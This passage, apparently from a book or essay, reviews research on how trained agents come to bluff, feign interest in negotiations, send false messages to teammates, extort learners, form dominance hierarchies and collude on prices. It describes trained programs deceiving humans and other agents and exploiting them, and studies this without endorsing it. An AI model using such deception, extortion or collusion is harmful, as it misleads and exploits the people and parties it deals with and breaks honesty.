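| Never | Always fold | 1 |
| Half the time | Folding and calling are equally good | 1.5 |
| Always | Always call | 1 |

If A bluffs with half its bad cards, one bet in three is a bluff. When B calls, it wins 4 chips a third of the time and loses 2 chips two-thirds of the time, so it breaks even on average. If A never bluffed, B would fold to every bet and A would make less from its good cards. At equilibrium B also calls half the bets, so A does equally well by bluffing or checking with a bad card.

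A player can bluff more often when betting larger amounts. With a bet of 4 chips into the same pot, two bets in five can be bluffs. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), the program Libratus beat champion poker players in 2017 partly by making aggressive "overbets", which top players did not use at the time.

Programs bluff in other games with hidden information. In the board game Stratego, players see where their opponent's pieces are but not their ranks. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) introduced DeepNash, a program trained only to approach an equilibrium. It learned to bluff, although its makers said they used words like "bluffing" and "deception" for convenience. Another program, introduced in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025), later beat the most decorated human Stratego player by a large margin.

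Bluffing seems to need few special conditions. It can arise wherever one party has private information, can suggest strength by putting something at stake, and faces someone who would rather not challenge real strength. That makes it a good candidate for a generic trait. But we can already calculate that bluffing is a good strategy under such rules, and each additional program that bluffs mostly confirms the calculation.

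Whether an equilibrium bluff deceives anyone is also debatable. B correctly believes that a third of A's bets are bluffs. On any particular hand, though, B may fold because it thinks A probably has the winning card when A does not. A gains from that wrong prediction, so the bluff meets the definition. Pied babblers that respond to a drongo's alarm calls may be in a similar position. If most alarms are real, responding can be worthwhile even though some are false.

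### Feigned interest in worthless items

Negotiation gives agents another reason to misrepresent what they have or want. In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) trained programs to divide a few books, hats and balls by exchanging messages in English. Each program is given only its own values for the items, which add up to 10 points for the whole collection. If the two programs do not agree, both get nothing.

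The programs first learned to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people. Lewis and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to raise the programs' scores in negotiations with a fixed copy of the imitating program. After every four reinforcement learning updates, they made one update on the human dialogues to keep the language from drifting. Some programs also planned each reply by generating ten possible messages, simulating five continuations of the conversation for each, and sending the message with the highest expected score.

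In one conversation, only the two hats had any value to the program. It began by offering its human partner the ball in exchange for everything else, including four books that were worthless to it. When the partner refused, it asked for only the hats. It scored 10 out of 10 and the human scored 6. Lewis and colleagues found "numerous cases" like this where a program feigned interest in a worthless item and later gave it up as a concession. They concluded that the programs had learned to deceive without anyone designing them to.

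The source of this tactic is unclear because the program learned from human dialogues. Lewis and colleagues say that the people in those dialogues were generally honest, and that a program that only imitated them would rarely produce a deceptive message. Planning could favour such a message because it led to a higher score. But the planning program chose from messages generated by its language model, which had learned from people. People also bluff in this game. In the same conversation, the human turned down the ball, saying it would bring them nothing, although it was worth 2 points to them.

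Lewis and colleagues did not report how often feigned interest occurred in the human dialogues, or in the programs before and after reinforcement learning. Without those figures we cannot tell whether reward created the tactic, made an existing one more common, or had little effect on it. The programs may also have asked for worthless items by accident, since a program that opens by asking for almost everything will include some. The evidence for feigned interest would be stronger if programs asked for worthless items mainly when their partner seemed to want them.

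Misleading language can also come from the training data. These programs sometimes began a message with "I agree" and then made a counter-offer. Lewis and colleagues suggest that the programs picked up a pattern in the human dialogues, where messages that began this way usually came at the end and rarely led to further bargaining. On this account, the programs learned to use a phrase that made a deal more likely without learning to use it truthfully.

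### When agents ignore free messages

*Emergent Communication through Negotiation* (Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018) used a similar game without human language. The agents divided peppers, cherries and strawberries, and could send each other strings of symbols that had no meaning at the start. Agents were free to lie, because the messages were what game theorists call cheap talk: sending one does not reduce the sender's reward or commit the sender to anything, and the receiver cannot check whether it is true.

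Over 20 training runs, pairs of self-interested agents obtained 77 per cent of the best possible joint reward with no communication and 75 per cent with cheap talk. They mostly repeated one symbol, and took turns at random to claim all the items. The agents did learn to bargain when each could see the other's proposed division, which was binding if accepted. Agents that instead received the sum of both rewards used the symbols well, which raised their result from 95 to 99 per cent.

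The incentive to lie explains the failure. If a symbol came to mean "I value the cherries most", an agent would gain by sending it whether or not it was true. Its partner would learn to ignore it, and the agent would then have no reason to send it. Cao and colleagues think the failure happened partly because their agents had no memory of earlier games, so a liar faced no later punishment.

*Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020), a review, reports that a 2019 study found similar failures with cheap talk among self-interested agents in sequential social dilemmas. Language models do much better, but they already share a language. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), free messages raised the joint efficiency of pairs of models from 18 to 63 per cent under competitive conditions.

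Cao and colleagues' self-interested agents had no listener to deceive, just as the agents in Fruit Market had nothing to steal. An agent can gain by lying only if the other agent has some reason to act on messages of that kind.

### Lying to a team that listens

Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020), in *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, placed a selfish agent among listeners of this kind. They first trained a team of cooperative agents to share what they saw. They then replaced one member with an agent that learned only from its own reward, while the others stopped learning. In two of the three tasks, six agents earned reward by covering new squares, so any square one agent covered was lost to the others. In the third, 16 agents had to reach their own goals without occupying the same square.

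The selfish agent learned to send false messages, with no bonus for doing so, and more than doubled its reward in every task:

| Task | Selfish agent without messages | With messages to a fixed team | After the team learned to respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covering a whole map | 45.5 | 103.7 | 32.9 |
| Covering half a map | 27.6 | 90.9 | 10.4 |
| Reaching separate goals | 17.8 | 37.7 | 5.6 |

To find out what the messages meant, Blumenkamp and Prorok trained another network to reconstruct an honest agent's observations from its messages. Given the selfish agent's messages, this network produced a false picture of which squares that agent had covered. The messages also distorted the other agents' estimates of what the team had covered. This fits the definition of deception better than green's behaviour in Rescue the General, because the researchers measured the false information, its effect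 on the others and the selfish agent's gain.

In another test, Blumenkamp and Prorok separated the selfish agent from the team so that they no longer competed for squares. The messages then made no difference to anyone's reward. Lying to a trusting team therefore depended on having something to compete for, as we would expect if it were a generic response to competition.

But the setup favoured the selfish agent in two ways. Its teammates relied on its messages because they had been trained with honest partners, and at first the researchers did not let them learn from being misled. Once they could learn, they recovered their losses, and the selfish agent ended up with less reward than it had earned without messages. The learning algorithm also calculated how changes in the selfish agent's messages would alter its teammates' actions, which an ordinary independent learner would have to discover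 by trial and error. The experiment shows that reward can produce deception in an agent with no evolutionary history, but not that such deception would last among agents that keep learning.

### Robots whose controllers evolved

A team can also come to rely on a signal that nobody taught it. In *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007) simulated colonies of ten robots searching for food. Food and poison both gave off red light, and a robot could tell them apart only from very close. Robots could also switch on a blue light without penalty. Only eight robots could fit around the food, so a robot that attracted others risked being pushed away.

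These robots did not learn during their lives. A string of 240 bits set the strengths of the 30 connections in each robot's neural network. The strings started out random and evolved over 500 generations through selection, mutation and recombination. Floreano and colleagues varied whether colony members were identical or unrelated, and whether selection favoured the best individuals or the best colonies. They repeated each of the four combinations 20 times.

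In three of the combinations, the robots evolved useful signals and found more food than robots without lights. Some colonies lit up near food and approached blue light, while others lit up near poison and avoided it. Misleading signals evolved only when the robots were unrelated and selection acted on individuals. In all 20 repeats of that combination, robots tended to light up far from the food, and in 17 of them the others were still drawn to the light. These colonies did worse than colonies whose lights the researchers had disabled.

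The robots probably began to approach blue light because it happened to be a sign of food. Early on they lit up at random, but as they got better at finding food, more of them gathered near it and more of the light came from there. Approaching the light therefore helped robots find food. Robots could then gain by lighting up elsewhere and drawing competitors away. The symbols in the negotiation game had no such accidental connection with anything useful, which may be why those agents never came to rely on them and so couldn't use them to mislead each other.

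In *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009) examined how robots' reliance on each other's light to find food rose and fell. When they forced robots to light up at random, the light became a better guide to food over the generations, and the robots grew more attracted to it. When they let light emission evolve, its value as a guide peaked at generation 16 and then fell sharply, because robots that lit up near food attracted competitors. By the last ten generations, 61.5 per cent of robots never lit up near food.

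The light never became completely uninformative, however. As it became a less reliable guide to food, other robots responded to it less. A robot therefore lost less by lighting up near food, and selection against doing so weakened. About 11 per cent of robots still lit up for more than half the time they were near food. Suppressing a signal is closer to hiding than to lying, although robots that stay dark near food also make the light elsewhere more misleading.

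Because the robots' controllers evolved, the experiment cannot show what agents without an evolutionary history would do, but it does bear on Zador and LeCun's explanation. All four combinations involved selection, but misleading signals evolved only when unrelated individuals competed with each other. When colony members were identical, even individual selection led to useful signals. Selection alone was therefore not enough to make the robots deceptive, and whether they misled each other depended on who benefited from their signals.

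## Dominance hierarchies among trained agents

An agent can steal or mislead in a single encounter, but one agent outranks another only if the two meet repeatedly and the same one keeps giving way. Pairs of aggressive agents in Gathering had no such ranking. Rachum and colleagues built a game in which the only thing for agents to learn is when to give way.

### Chicken Coop

The game of Chicken takes its name from a contest in which two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses. Each player chooses "hawk", which means insisting on a contested resource, or "dove", which means yielding it. Rachum and colleagues gave each player these rewards:

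| | Other plays dove | Other plays hawk |
|---|---|---|
| Dove | R = 0 | S = −2 |
| Hawk | T = 5 | P = −10 |

A player does best by playing dove against a hawk, since a payoff of −2 is better than −10, and hawk against a dove. The game therefore has two equilibria in which neither player randomizes. Either A takes the resource and B yields, or the reverse.

Chicken Coop extends this to six agents. In each episode the environment pairs them at random, and each pair plays Chicken once. An agent observes only its opponent's number, not how the other pairs behave or what happened the last time it met this opponent. Each agent has its own neural network and learns from its own reward by proximal policy optimisation.

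Rachum and colleagues define an agent's aggressiveness towards an opponent as the share of their meetings in which it plays hawk. If A's aggressiveness towards B exceeds B's towards A by more than 0.55, A is dominant and B subordinate. For example, A dominates B if A plays hawk in 90 per cent of their meetings and B in 10 per cent. If the two choose independently, a dominant agent takes the resource unopposed in at least 55 per cent of meetings. They call the absolute difference between the two agents' aggressiveness the pair's "rapport".

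### Why one of them yields

Suppose B plays hawk with probability h. On average A then receives

dove: −2h

hawk: 5(1 − h) − 10h = 5 − 15h

These are equal when h = 5/13, or about 38 per cent. If both agents play hawk this often, neither gains by changing, so this is a third equilibrium, called mixed because the players choose at random. But each agent averages only about −0.77 per meeting, because the two collide 15 per cent of the time. Two agents that always played dove would get 0 each. If one always yields to the other, it gets −2 and the other gets 5, an average of 1.5.

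Learners are also unlikely to stay at the mixed equilibrium. As in the apple game, chance decides which agent plays hawk more often. Once A plays hawk in more than 5/13 of their meetings and B in fewer, A earns more reward from hawk and B earns more from dove, so their strategies move further apart.

Taking turns would also give agents an average reward of 1.5 per meeting, without leaving anyone permanently worse off. *How individuals learn to take turns* describes learners that come to alternate between two routes, but their choices depend on what happened in the previous round. Agents in Chicken Coop can't see the result of their last meeting, so they can't tell whose turn it is. They also have no shared signal, such as a traffic light, to coordinate who goes and who waits. That leaves mainly the opponent's number to determine who yields. The hierarchy is therefore partly due to the experimenters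 leaving out this information. Letting agents see the result of their last meeting would show whether the hierarchy persists when they can take turns.

A related model gives some reason to think it often would. In *Dominance, Sharing, and Assessment in an Iterated Hawk–Dove Game*, Hall, Porter and Dawkins (2019) simulated pairs of animals that meet repeatedly and can respond to the previous round. Two doves share the resource equally, and one animal may be more likely to win a fight. Sharing was stable only when fights did little harm and the animals were evenly matched, while dominance was stable in most other situations. However, the researchers tested strategies for evolutionary stability rather than training agents to find them.

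In Chicken Coop, two doves get nothing, while a dominant and a subordinate agent together earn 3, so a hierarchy is better for the group than peace. The game therefore fails one of Leibo and colleagues' conditions for a social dilemma, that a pair must earn more from mutual cooperation than from one-sided exploitation. The benefit to the group should not affect whether a hierarchy forms, because each agent learns only from its own reward. If an agent lost 6 instead of 2 by yielding, the same two equilibria would exist, even though the average reward would fall to −0.5 and peace would be better for the group.

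The result depends on a collision being worse than yielding. If P were −1 and S still −2, hawk would be the best reply whatever the other agent did, and no agent would learn to yield.

### What each rank earns

In a strict rank order of six agents, the reward depends on how many of the other five an agent dominates:

| Opponents dominated | Average reward per meeting |
|---|---|
| 5 | 5.0 |
| 4 | 3.6 |
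| 3 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 0.8 |
| 1 | −0.6 |
| 0 | −2.0 |

Only the bottom agent does worse than the −0.77 it would get if everyone played the mixed equilibrium. But it can't do better by changing its own policy alone, because all five opponents play hawk against it and switching to hawk would bring it −10 per meeting.

Rachum and colleagues describe the higher-ranking agents as enforcing the hierarchy, because a subordinate that plays hawk usually causes a collision. The collision gives the challenger a reward 8 lower than yielding would, and gives the dominant agent a reward 15 lower than an unopposed win would. The dominant agent plays hawk because the subordinate usually yields, not because it has learned to punish, and hawk remains its better choice as long as the subordinate plays hawk in fewer than 5/13 of their meetings.

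### Three hundred populations

The 300 populations settled into 248 different hierarchies. Most of these appeared in only one population, and the most common appeared in three. Seventeen of the 248 contained a cycle, in which, for example, A dominates B, B dominates C and C dominates A. The other 231 were strict rank orders, which biologists call linear hierarchies.

There is no obvious reason for the pairs to form a strict rank order. Six agents form 15 pairs, and either agent in a pair can be dominant, so there are 2¹⁵ = 32,768 possible hierarchies. Only 6! = 720 of them are strict rank orders. If a coin toss had decided dominance in each pair, about 7 of the 300 populations would have had a strict rank order. About 283 did, assuming that each cyclic hierarchy appeared only once.

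Which agent held which rank, on the other hand, looks arbitrary. If 283 populations each drew one of the 720 orders at random, some orders would come up more than once, and the expected number of different orders would be

720 × [1 − (719/720)²⁸³] ≈ 234

The populations produced 231, well within the range of chance. Seeing the most common order three times would also be unsurprising.

The rewards explain why one agent in each pair yields, but not why the results form a consistent order. The order probably arises because each agent uses one network for all its opponents, so learning to play hawk against one may make it more aggressive towards the rest. Many animals show a similar "winner–loser effect", in which winning one contest makes an individual more likely to win the next, and losing makes it less likely. Agents may also differ in how aggressively they play before training, which would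 give some an early advantage over every opponent.

Biologists have proposed much the same two explanations for animals. *Hierarchical development of dominance through the winner-loser effect and socio-spatial structure* (van Haeringen and Hemelrijk, 2022) contrasts the view that rank reflects attributes such as body size with the view that it develops from self-reinforcing experience. Random contests between equals do not seem to be enough to produce a hierarchy. Hermanussen, Dammhahn and colleagues (2023) simulated such contests in *Winner-loser effects improve social network efficiency between competitors*, and few groups of three formed a consistent order.

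Researchers could test the explanation for Chicken Coop by replacing each network with a table that stores a separate probability of playing hawk against each opponent. If all the probabilities started equal, every pair would learn independently, and about 98 per cent of populations should contain a cycle. That result would mean that yielding comes from the rewards, while linear rank comes from learners generalising between opponents. Animals generalise too, so Powell and Mariscal's concern about shared machinery would apply more to linear rank than to yielding.

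### Recognising the opponent

To test whether the hierarchy depends on recognition, Rachum and colleagues replaced the opponent's number with a random one at rates from 0 to 100 per cent, in steps of 10, and trained ten populations at each rate. Rapport rose more when agents could identify their opponents more accurately. Since only the accuracy of the number changed, this is good evidence that recognition helps cause the hierarchy.

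Some dominance could still form without recognition. Suppose two agents always play hawk and four always play dove, whoever they meet. Each hawk meets the other hawk once in five meetings, so it averages 2 per meeting, compared with −0.4 if it switched to dove. Each dove meets a hawk twice in five meetings and averages −0.8, compared with −1 if it switched to hawk. No agent gains by changing, so this is an equilibrium, and the hawks dominate the doves in eight of the 15 pairs. But the two hawks keep colliding, and the four doves have no order among themselves. With recognition, these remaining seven pairs can also settle who yields.

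### Passing the order to newcomers

A settled hierarchy can also outlast most of the agents that formed it. Rachum and colleagues trained ten populations until their hierarchies were stable. They then moved up to four experienced agents from one of these populations into a new group, filled the remaining places with untrained agents, and trained the newcomers. Each newcomer had the number of an agent from the old population. For pairs made up only of newcomers, the researchers counted how often the same number was dominant as in the old population.

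Guessing would give 50 per cent. With two experienced agents and four newcomers, the median was 80 per cent, over 300 such groups.

The newcomers could do this without learning the whole hierarchy. An experienced agent in the middle of the order plays dove against agents whose numbers used to rank above it and hawk against those whose numbers used to rank below. Newcomers with the higher-ranking numbers therefore learn to play hawk against it, and the others learn to play dove. If they also play this way against each other, any two newcomers with an experienced agent between their ranks will end up in the old order.

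Two experienced agents chosen at random separate half of the newcomer pairs on average. If those pairs always matched the old hierarchy and newcomers not separated in this way fell into a random order, the newcomers would match the old hierarchy in 75 per cent of pairs on average, with a median of five pairs in six, or 83 per cent. This is close to the experimental result.

Rachum and colleagues present the experiment as a step towards cultural evolution in artificial agents, in which a pattern of behaviour survives as the agents that carry it are replaced. Here the pattern is a convention that agents with certain numbers give way to agents with others. A newcomer gets a high rank because of its number, not because it is stronger or learns faster.

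Animals may settle contests by convention too, but the evidence is mixed. *Game theory in biology* (Leimar and McNamara, 2023) describes an experiment on speckled wood butterflies, whose males defend patches of sunlight on the forest floor. An experimenter netted the owner of a patch and released him after another male had taken it over. The new owner won every time, as if both males followed a rule that owners win. In later field observations, however, males that had left their patches usually won them back from the new occupant. Leimar and McNamara conclude that owners probably win mainly because they are better fighters or value the territory more.

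### Hens and mice

Rachum and colleagues compared their agents with 14 groups of four white Leghorn hens, which other researchers had watched for two days. Both agents and hens tended to keep their positions, whether high or low. The comparison was made by eye and shows little more than that both hierarchies were stable.

The comparison with mice used data from 20 groups of 12 male mice, observed for 22 days, and 30 populations of 12 agents. For each rank, the researchers calculated how often a single individual held it, rather than several tied in a cycle. Cycles were least common at the top and bottom of the order in both mice and agents.

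But Rachum and colleagues chose the agents' learning rate, 15 times the rate in the main experiment, to make the two sets of results as similar as possible. The similarity therefore shows that Chicken Coop can produce a mouse-like pattern, but not that it would have predicted one.

The pattern may also have a simple explanation that has little to do with mice or learning. Suppose an order is almost linear, but an individual occasionally dominates the one two places above it. This creates a cycle of three neighbouring ranks. The top rank belongs to one set of three neighbours, the second to two, and ranks in the middle to three. Almost any process that makes occasional local exceptions to a rank order will therefore produce fewer cycles at the ends.

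A higher learning rate can also make ranks less stable. In preliminary experiments, agents seemed to settle into one rank and later moved to another. Animals change rank too, but a researcher can make a population of trained agents look more or less settled by choosing the learning rate.

### Hierarchies from fixed rules

DomWorld, an older model of animal groups, produces hierarchies without any reward. Its agents move around in a simulated space, approach others that are far away and, in the version compared with hens, attack any that come too close. Each has a score for its fighting power. If A's score is a and B's is b, A wins with probability a/(a + b), and the scores then change:

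winner's new score = old score + k × (1 − winner's chance of winning)

The loser's score falls by the same amount. The constant k represents the intensity of aggression. If two agents with scores of 10 fight and k is 9, the winner's score rises to 14.5 and the loser's falls to 5.5, so the winner's chance of winning their next fight rises from 50 to 72.5 per cent. The winner–loser effect is written into the rules, whereas in Chicken Coop anything like it has to come from learning.

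van Haeringen and Hemelrijk compared DomWorld with groups of four hens. They raised k until the hierarchies were as linear as those of the hens, so the match in the first row below is there by design:

| | DomWorld | Hens |
|---|---|---|
| Time in a fully linear state | 98% | About 98% |
| Fights in an unbroken series within one pair | 52% | 49% |
| Longest series | 17 | About 120 |
| Reversals within a pair that came in the first 60 interactions | 9% | 51% |

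The share of fights that came in a series is better evidence for the model, because the researchers did not adjust k to match it. The model fits the last two rows badly. Van Haeringen and Hemelrijk suggest that this is partly because the caged hens could not escape an attacker, while DomWorld's agents could flee without limit. The model also simulates whole fights, whereas the hen study counted single pecks.

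Removing the winner–loser effect lowered linearity only from 98 to 96 per cent. In that version the scores stayed fixed at the values they had reached in the full model, so the agents were unequal from the start. The test shows that lasting differences in strength can keep a hierarchy linear, but not whether equal agents would form a linear hierarchy without the effect.

### Learning that has itself evolved

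In 2021 the biologist Olof Leimar published SocDom, a model that combines reinforcement learning with natural selection. Individuals learn during their lives how aggressive to be towards each group member. Their genes set how fast they learn, how aggressive they are at first, and how far they apply a lesson about one opponent to others. According to Stockholm University's page *Olof Leimar*, evolution favoured individuals that recognised each other, learned by watching others fight, and generalised between opponents only to a limited extent.

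Leimar and Bshary (2022), in *Reproductive skew, fighting costs and winner–loser effects in social dominance evolution*, extended the model. They simulated 2,000 groups of eight individuals that differed in fighting ability and could judge a rival's ability imperfectly. Fights caused damage that weakened individuals and could kill them. Stable hierarchies formed in all 12 cases they analysed, and most pairs settled who was dominant in their first contest. Stronger individuals tended to rank higher, which cannot happen in Chicken Coop because its agents are equally strong.

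SocDom combines learning and evolution, so it cannot show by itself which one is necessary. In Chicken Coop, agents form hierarchies using an ordinary learning algorithm that wasn't tuned by simulated evolution. Selection can change how a learner behaves in contests, but agents don't need it to develop a stable order of who yields to whom.

Some more recent studies use the word "hierarchy" for something other than dominance. In *From Cooperation to Hierarchy* (2026), Mao and Tino simulate agents that inherit their ability from their parents and follow fixed rules. Stable hierarchies of influence appeared reliably only when mutations were large enough, but the rules already made abler agents more likely to lead and gave them a larger share of the food.

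*Emergence of Hierarchies in Multi-Agent Self-Organizing Systems Pursuing a Joint Objective* (2025) studies agents with a shared goal. It measures how much each agent's actions depend on the states of the others and calls the less dependent agent in a pair the leader. It sets no minimum for the difference in dependence, so almost any group would count as having a hierarchy. An agent can also follow another without giving anything up, so the study doesn't test whether agents learn to dominate.

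### Whether high rank is a goal

An agent at the top of Chicken Coop plays hawk against all five others, but it need not be seeking status. *Dominance in a socially dynamic setting*, a study of ravens, points out that dominance is a relationship within a pair and not a property of an individual. A Chicken Coop agent has information only about its own relationships. It never observes its rank, and its reward would be the same if the opponents that yield to it stopped yielding to one another. To behave as it does, it only has to choose hawk or dove for each opponent's number.

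Some animals do seem to respond to rank itself. In *Social Feedback and the Emergence of Rank in Animal Society*, Hobson and DeDeo (2015) studied two newly formed groups of captive monk parakeets. After about a week, the parakeets began directing more of their aggression at birds close to them in rank. Chicken Coop's agents could not do this even if it increased their reward, because the environment chooses their opponents.

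The agents would gain from a higher rank, since dominating one more opponent adds 1.4 to their reward per meeting. To rise, an agent would have to keep playing hawk against a superior until the superior yielded. Each collision would bring 8 less reward than yielding, and each later win would bring 7 more. An agent that gave enough weight to later rewards and expected its rival to yield might make the challenge. But each episode ends after one meeting, so the learning algorithm does not count rewards from later meetings as a benefit of the challenge. It also does not account for how the rival will learn.

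Rachum and colleagues suggest training agents with algorithms that account for how others learn, which they think might produce strategies for gaining rank. They also suggest penalizing high rank. Either change would make the game a better test of status-seeking, especially if agents could see the whole hierarchy. If an agent gave up reward to rise in rank, and kept doing so after rank stopped bringing any benefit, we would have good reason to say it had acquired a drive.

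The evolutionary models come closer to such a drive. In Leimar and Bshary's simulation, individuals inherit how rewarding they find aggression, apart from anything it wins them, so selection can produce learners that value aggression partly for its own sake. McNamara, Dall and colleagues (2024), in *The evolutionary consequences of learning under competition*, likewise found that biases in how learners value different actions evolve readily in hawk–dove and similar games.

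This partly supports Zador and LeCun. An internal reward for aggression appears in these models because selection acts on what individuals find rewarding. Chicken Coop's agents cannot change their reward in this way, so any such motive would have to come from whoever designs the reward or from training that can shape an agent's own goals.

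## Free-riding, extortion and price collusion

An agent can profit at others' expense without attacking them, stealing from them or making them yield, for example just by leaving the work to them.

### Leaving the cleaning to others

In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) built a game called Clean Up, in which five agents share an orchard and a river that waters it. An agent gets a reward of 1 for each apple it collects. Waste builds up in the river and slows the growth of apples, stopping it completely above a certain level. Each game starts just above that level, so no apples grow until an agent cleans the river. Cleaning brings no reward, and because the river is some distance from the orchard, an agent misses out on apples while it cleans.

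Suppose an agent spends time cleaning that it could have used to collect two apples. Five more apples grow as a result, and the group's five agents share them equally. The group gains three apples overall, but the cleaner loses one because it gave up two and gets only one back. An agent living alone would keep all five, so it would gain three by cleaning.

Agents that learned independently from their own apples failed to keep the river clean. Each had an incentive to leave the cleaning to others. Hughes and colleagues add that the apples appear well after the cleaning, so a learning algorithm struggles to connect the two. Agents could also fine one another, which lowered the sender's reward by 1 and the target's by 50. Fines discourage free-riding but don't directly reward cleaning.

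*Beyond Scalar Rewards* suggests that the second reason is important. In its version, ten agents share the river and each use of the cleaning beam carries a penalty of 1. Q-learners earned a total reward of −0.16 per step, even though the experimenter had adjusted their rewards to encourage cooperation. When all ten agents ran the same program, written by a language model, the total reached 2.75. A dirty river can therefore result from agents failing to learn how to cooperate, as well as from free-riding.

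"Free-riders" is also an odd name for the failed groups, since nobody in them was doing work that others could benefit from. Hughes and colleagues did get agents to keep cleaning by reducing an agent's reward when it did better than others. Two of the five then did most of the cleaning, and all five could eat. Free-riding, like theft in the Trading Game, can last only if somebody has another reason to keep providing the goods, and in Clean Up the experimenters had to supply that reason.

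### A strategy for extortion

An extortioner doesn't wait for others to be useful, but makes it worth their while. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, proved that this is possible in a prisoner's dilemma that two players repeat indefinitely. They used rewards of 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 5 and 0 when only one defects. Player X looks only at the last round and then cooperates with these probabilities:

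| Last round | Probability that X cooperates |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 |
| Only X cooperated | 1/2 |
| Only Y cooperated | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 |

Whatever Y does, the two average scores then obey

X's score − 1 = 3 × (Y's score − 1)

so X gains three times as much as Y from any improvement on mutual defection. If Y always defects, X soon stops cooperating and both get 1. If Y always cooperates, let x be the share of rounds in which X cooperates too. Then

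x = (11/13)x + (7/26)(1 − x)

which gives x = 7/11. Y averages 3 × 7/11 = 1.91, and X averages 3 × 7/11 + 5 × 4/11 = 3.73. Y cannot do better against this strategy than by cooperating every time, though it gets much less than the 3 it would get from a fair partner.

X can replace the 3 in the equation with a larger number, but as the number grows, Y's best score falls towards 1, where Y has no reason to cooperate. Press and Dyson also point out that Y can refuse. If Y realises that X might change its strategy, Y can defect to try to get better terms, although this lowers both players' scores. A player that only adjusts its own choices to raise its own score can't reason this way, so it gives in.

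People also sometimes give in to extortion. In the laboratory experiments of *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, volunteers played against computer strategies, and more than half of the extortionate ones averaged a higher score than mutual cooperation would have given them.

### Learning to steer a learner

Press and Dyson found extortion with algebra, and *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) showed that an agent can learn it from reward. Their "shaper" plays 100 episodes against an opponent that updates its policy after each one. The shaper's reward is its total over all 100, so it can gain by accepting a poor result in one episode if this changes what the opponent learns. The simplest opponent is an ordinary independent learner, which Lu and colleagues call a "naive learner".

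Lu and colleagues compared the shaper with an older algorithm, LOLA, which takes account of its opponent's next learning step but looks no further. They used a prisoner's dilemma with −1 each for mutual cooperation, −2 each for mutual defection, and 0 and −3 when only one defects. They also used a version of Chicken in which going straight against a player that swerves brings 1 and costs the other player 1, while a crash costs both players 100. The average rewards per round were:

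| Players | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken |
|---|---|---|
| Two naive learners | −1.98 each | 0 each |
| Shaper against naive learner | −0.51 and −2.14 | 0.97 and −1.03 |
| Two shapers | −1.01 each | −0.01 each |
| Two LOLA agents | −1.09 each | −85.96 each |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the naive learner did worse than it would have by always defecting, a result that Press and Dyson's strategies cannot achieve. The shaper played tit-for-tat, copying its opponent's last move, until the learner had become fairly cooperative. It then alternated between an extortion-like policy and plain defection. Because the learner adjusted only gradually, it kept cooperating for a while after the shaper had stopped. This arguably counts as deception too, because the learner was acting on a false prediction that the shaper had encouraged.

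This trick no longer worked when Lu and colleagues replaced the naive learner with an opponent that could see the shaper's next policy and compute the best reply. The shaper then learned a strategy very close to Press and Dyson's extortion and averaged −0.71.

Rachum and colleagues had suggested that agents that account for how others learn might develop strategies for gaining rank. In Chicken, Lu and colleagues' shaper learned to make a naive learner subordinate. The shaper went straight while the naive learner swerved, and got nearly the full reward for doing so. It did badly against LOLA, which tends to go straight after its first update, but won when Lu and colleagues also let it choose its opening policy, because it could then commit first.

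When both sides try this, the outcome depends on how they learned. Two shapers in the prisoner's dilemma mostly arrived at tit-for-tat and did almost as well as permanent cooperators. Two LOLA agents in Chicken both went straight, each treating the other as a naive learner that would give way, and kept crashing. The shapers' good result is also partly due to their training, in which they first practised against naive learners and only gradually moved on to each other. Lu and colleagues chose this schedule because ordinary independent learning in such games is unstable and depends heavily on where it starts.

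The experimenters gave the shaper a big advantage in the two games above by letting it read its opponent's policy directly. In the Coin Game, where two players collect red and blue coins on a small grid, it saw only what happened in play. A player gets 1 point for any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. The shaper still scored 44.26 against −24.62 for an ordinary learner, while two ordinary learners playing each other scored 4.25 each. Other algorithms give similar results. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023) reports extortion-like policies in longer matrix games and the Coin Game, and *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024) reports them with a different learning method.

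None of these games has an action for extortion, which favours the generic reading. But in all of them, the victim learns in a simple way and the exploiter's reward covers the victim's whole course of learning. I expect extortion wherever one agent has this advantage over another, and much less of it between equals. The results roughly fit this when shapers played each other.

### Programs that set prices

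The fairest test of whether experimenters write bad behaviour into their worlds may be a world that somebody else designed. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, used a model that economists apply to many real industries. Two firms sell similar products, and the only thing either can do is choose a price. With their main settings, a firm that charges p₁ while its rival charges p₂ sells

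q₁ = e^(4(2 − p₁)) / [e^(4(2 − p₁)) + e^(4(2 − p₂)) + 1]

and makes a profit of (p₁ − 1)q₁, since each unit costs 1 to make. The 1 in the denominator stands for customers who buy neither product.

The competitive price, at which neither firm gains in a single period by changing its own price, is about 1.47 and gives each firm a profit of 0.22. If the firms acted as one monopoly, they would both charge about 1.93 and make 0.34 each. But if one charges 1.93 and the other 1.47, the firm with the lower price makes 0.37 and the other makes 0.12. This is a prisoner's dilemma in which a firm can hurt the other only by lowering its own price.

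Calvano and colleagues gave each firm a Q-learning program with 15 possible prices. The programs could see both prices from the previous period but could not communicate. They explored at random to begin with and less and less as time went on. Most needed hundreds of thousands of periods to settle down. The researchers then measured

profit gain = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

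so that 0 per cent means full competition and 100 per cent a perfect cartel. Across 10,000 combinations of learning and exploration settings, the gain lay between 70 and 90 per cent. It was 85 per cent at the setting they studied most closely, where they trained 1,000 pairs. With three firms it was 64 per cent, and with four it was 56 per cent.

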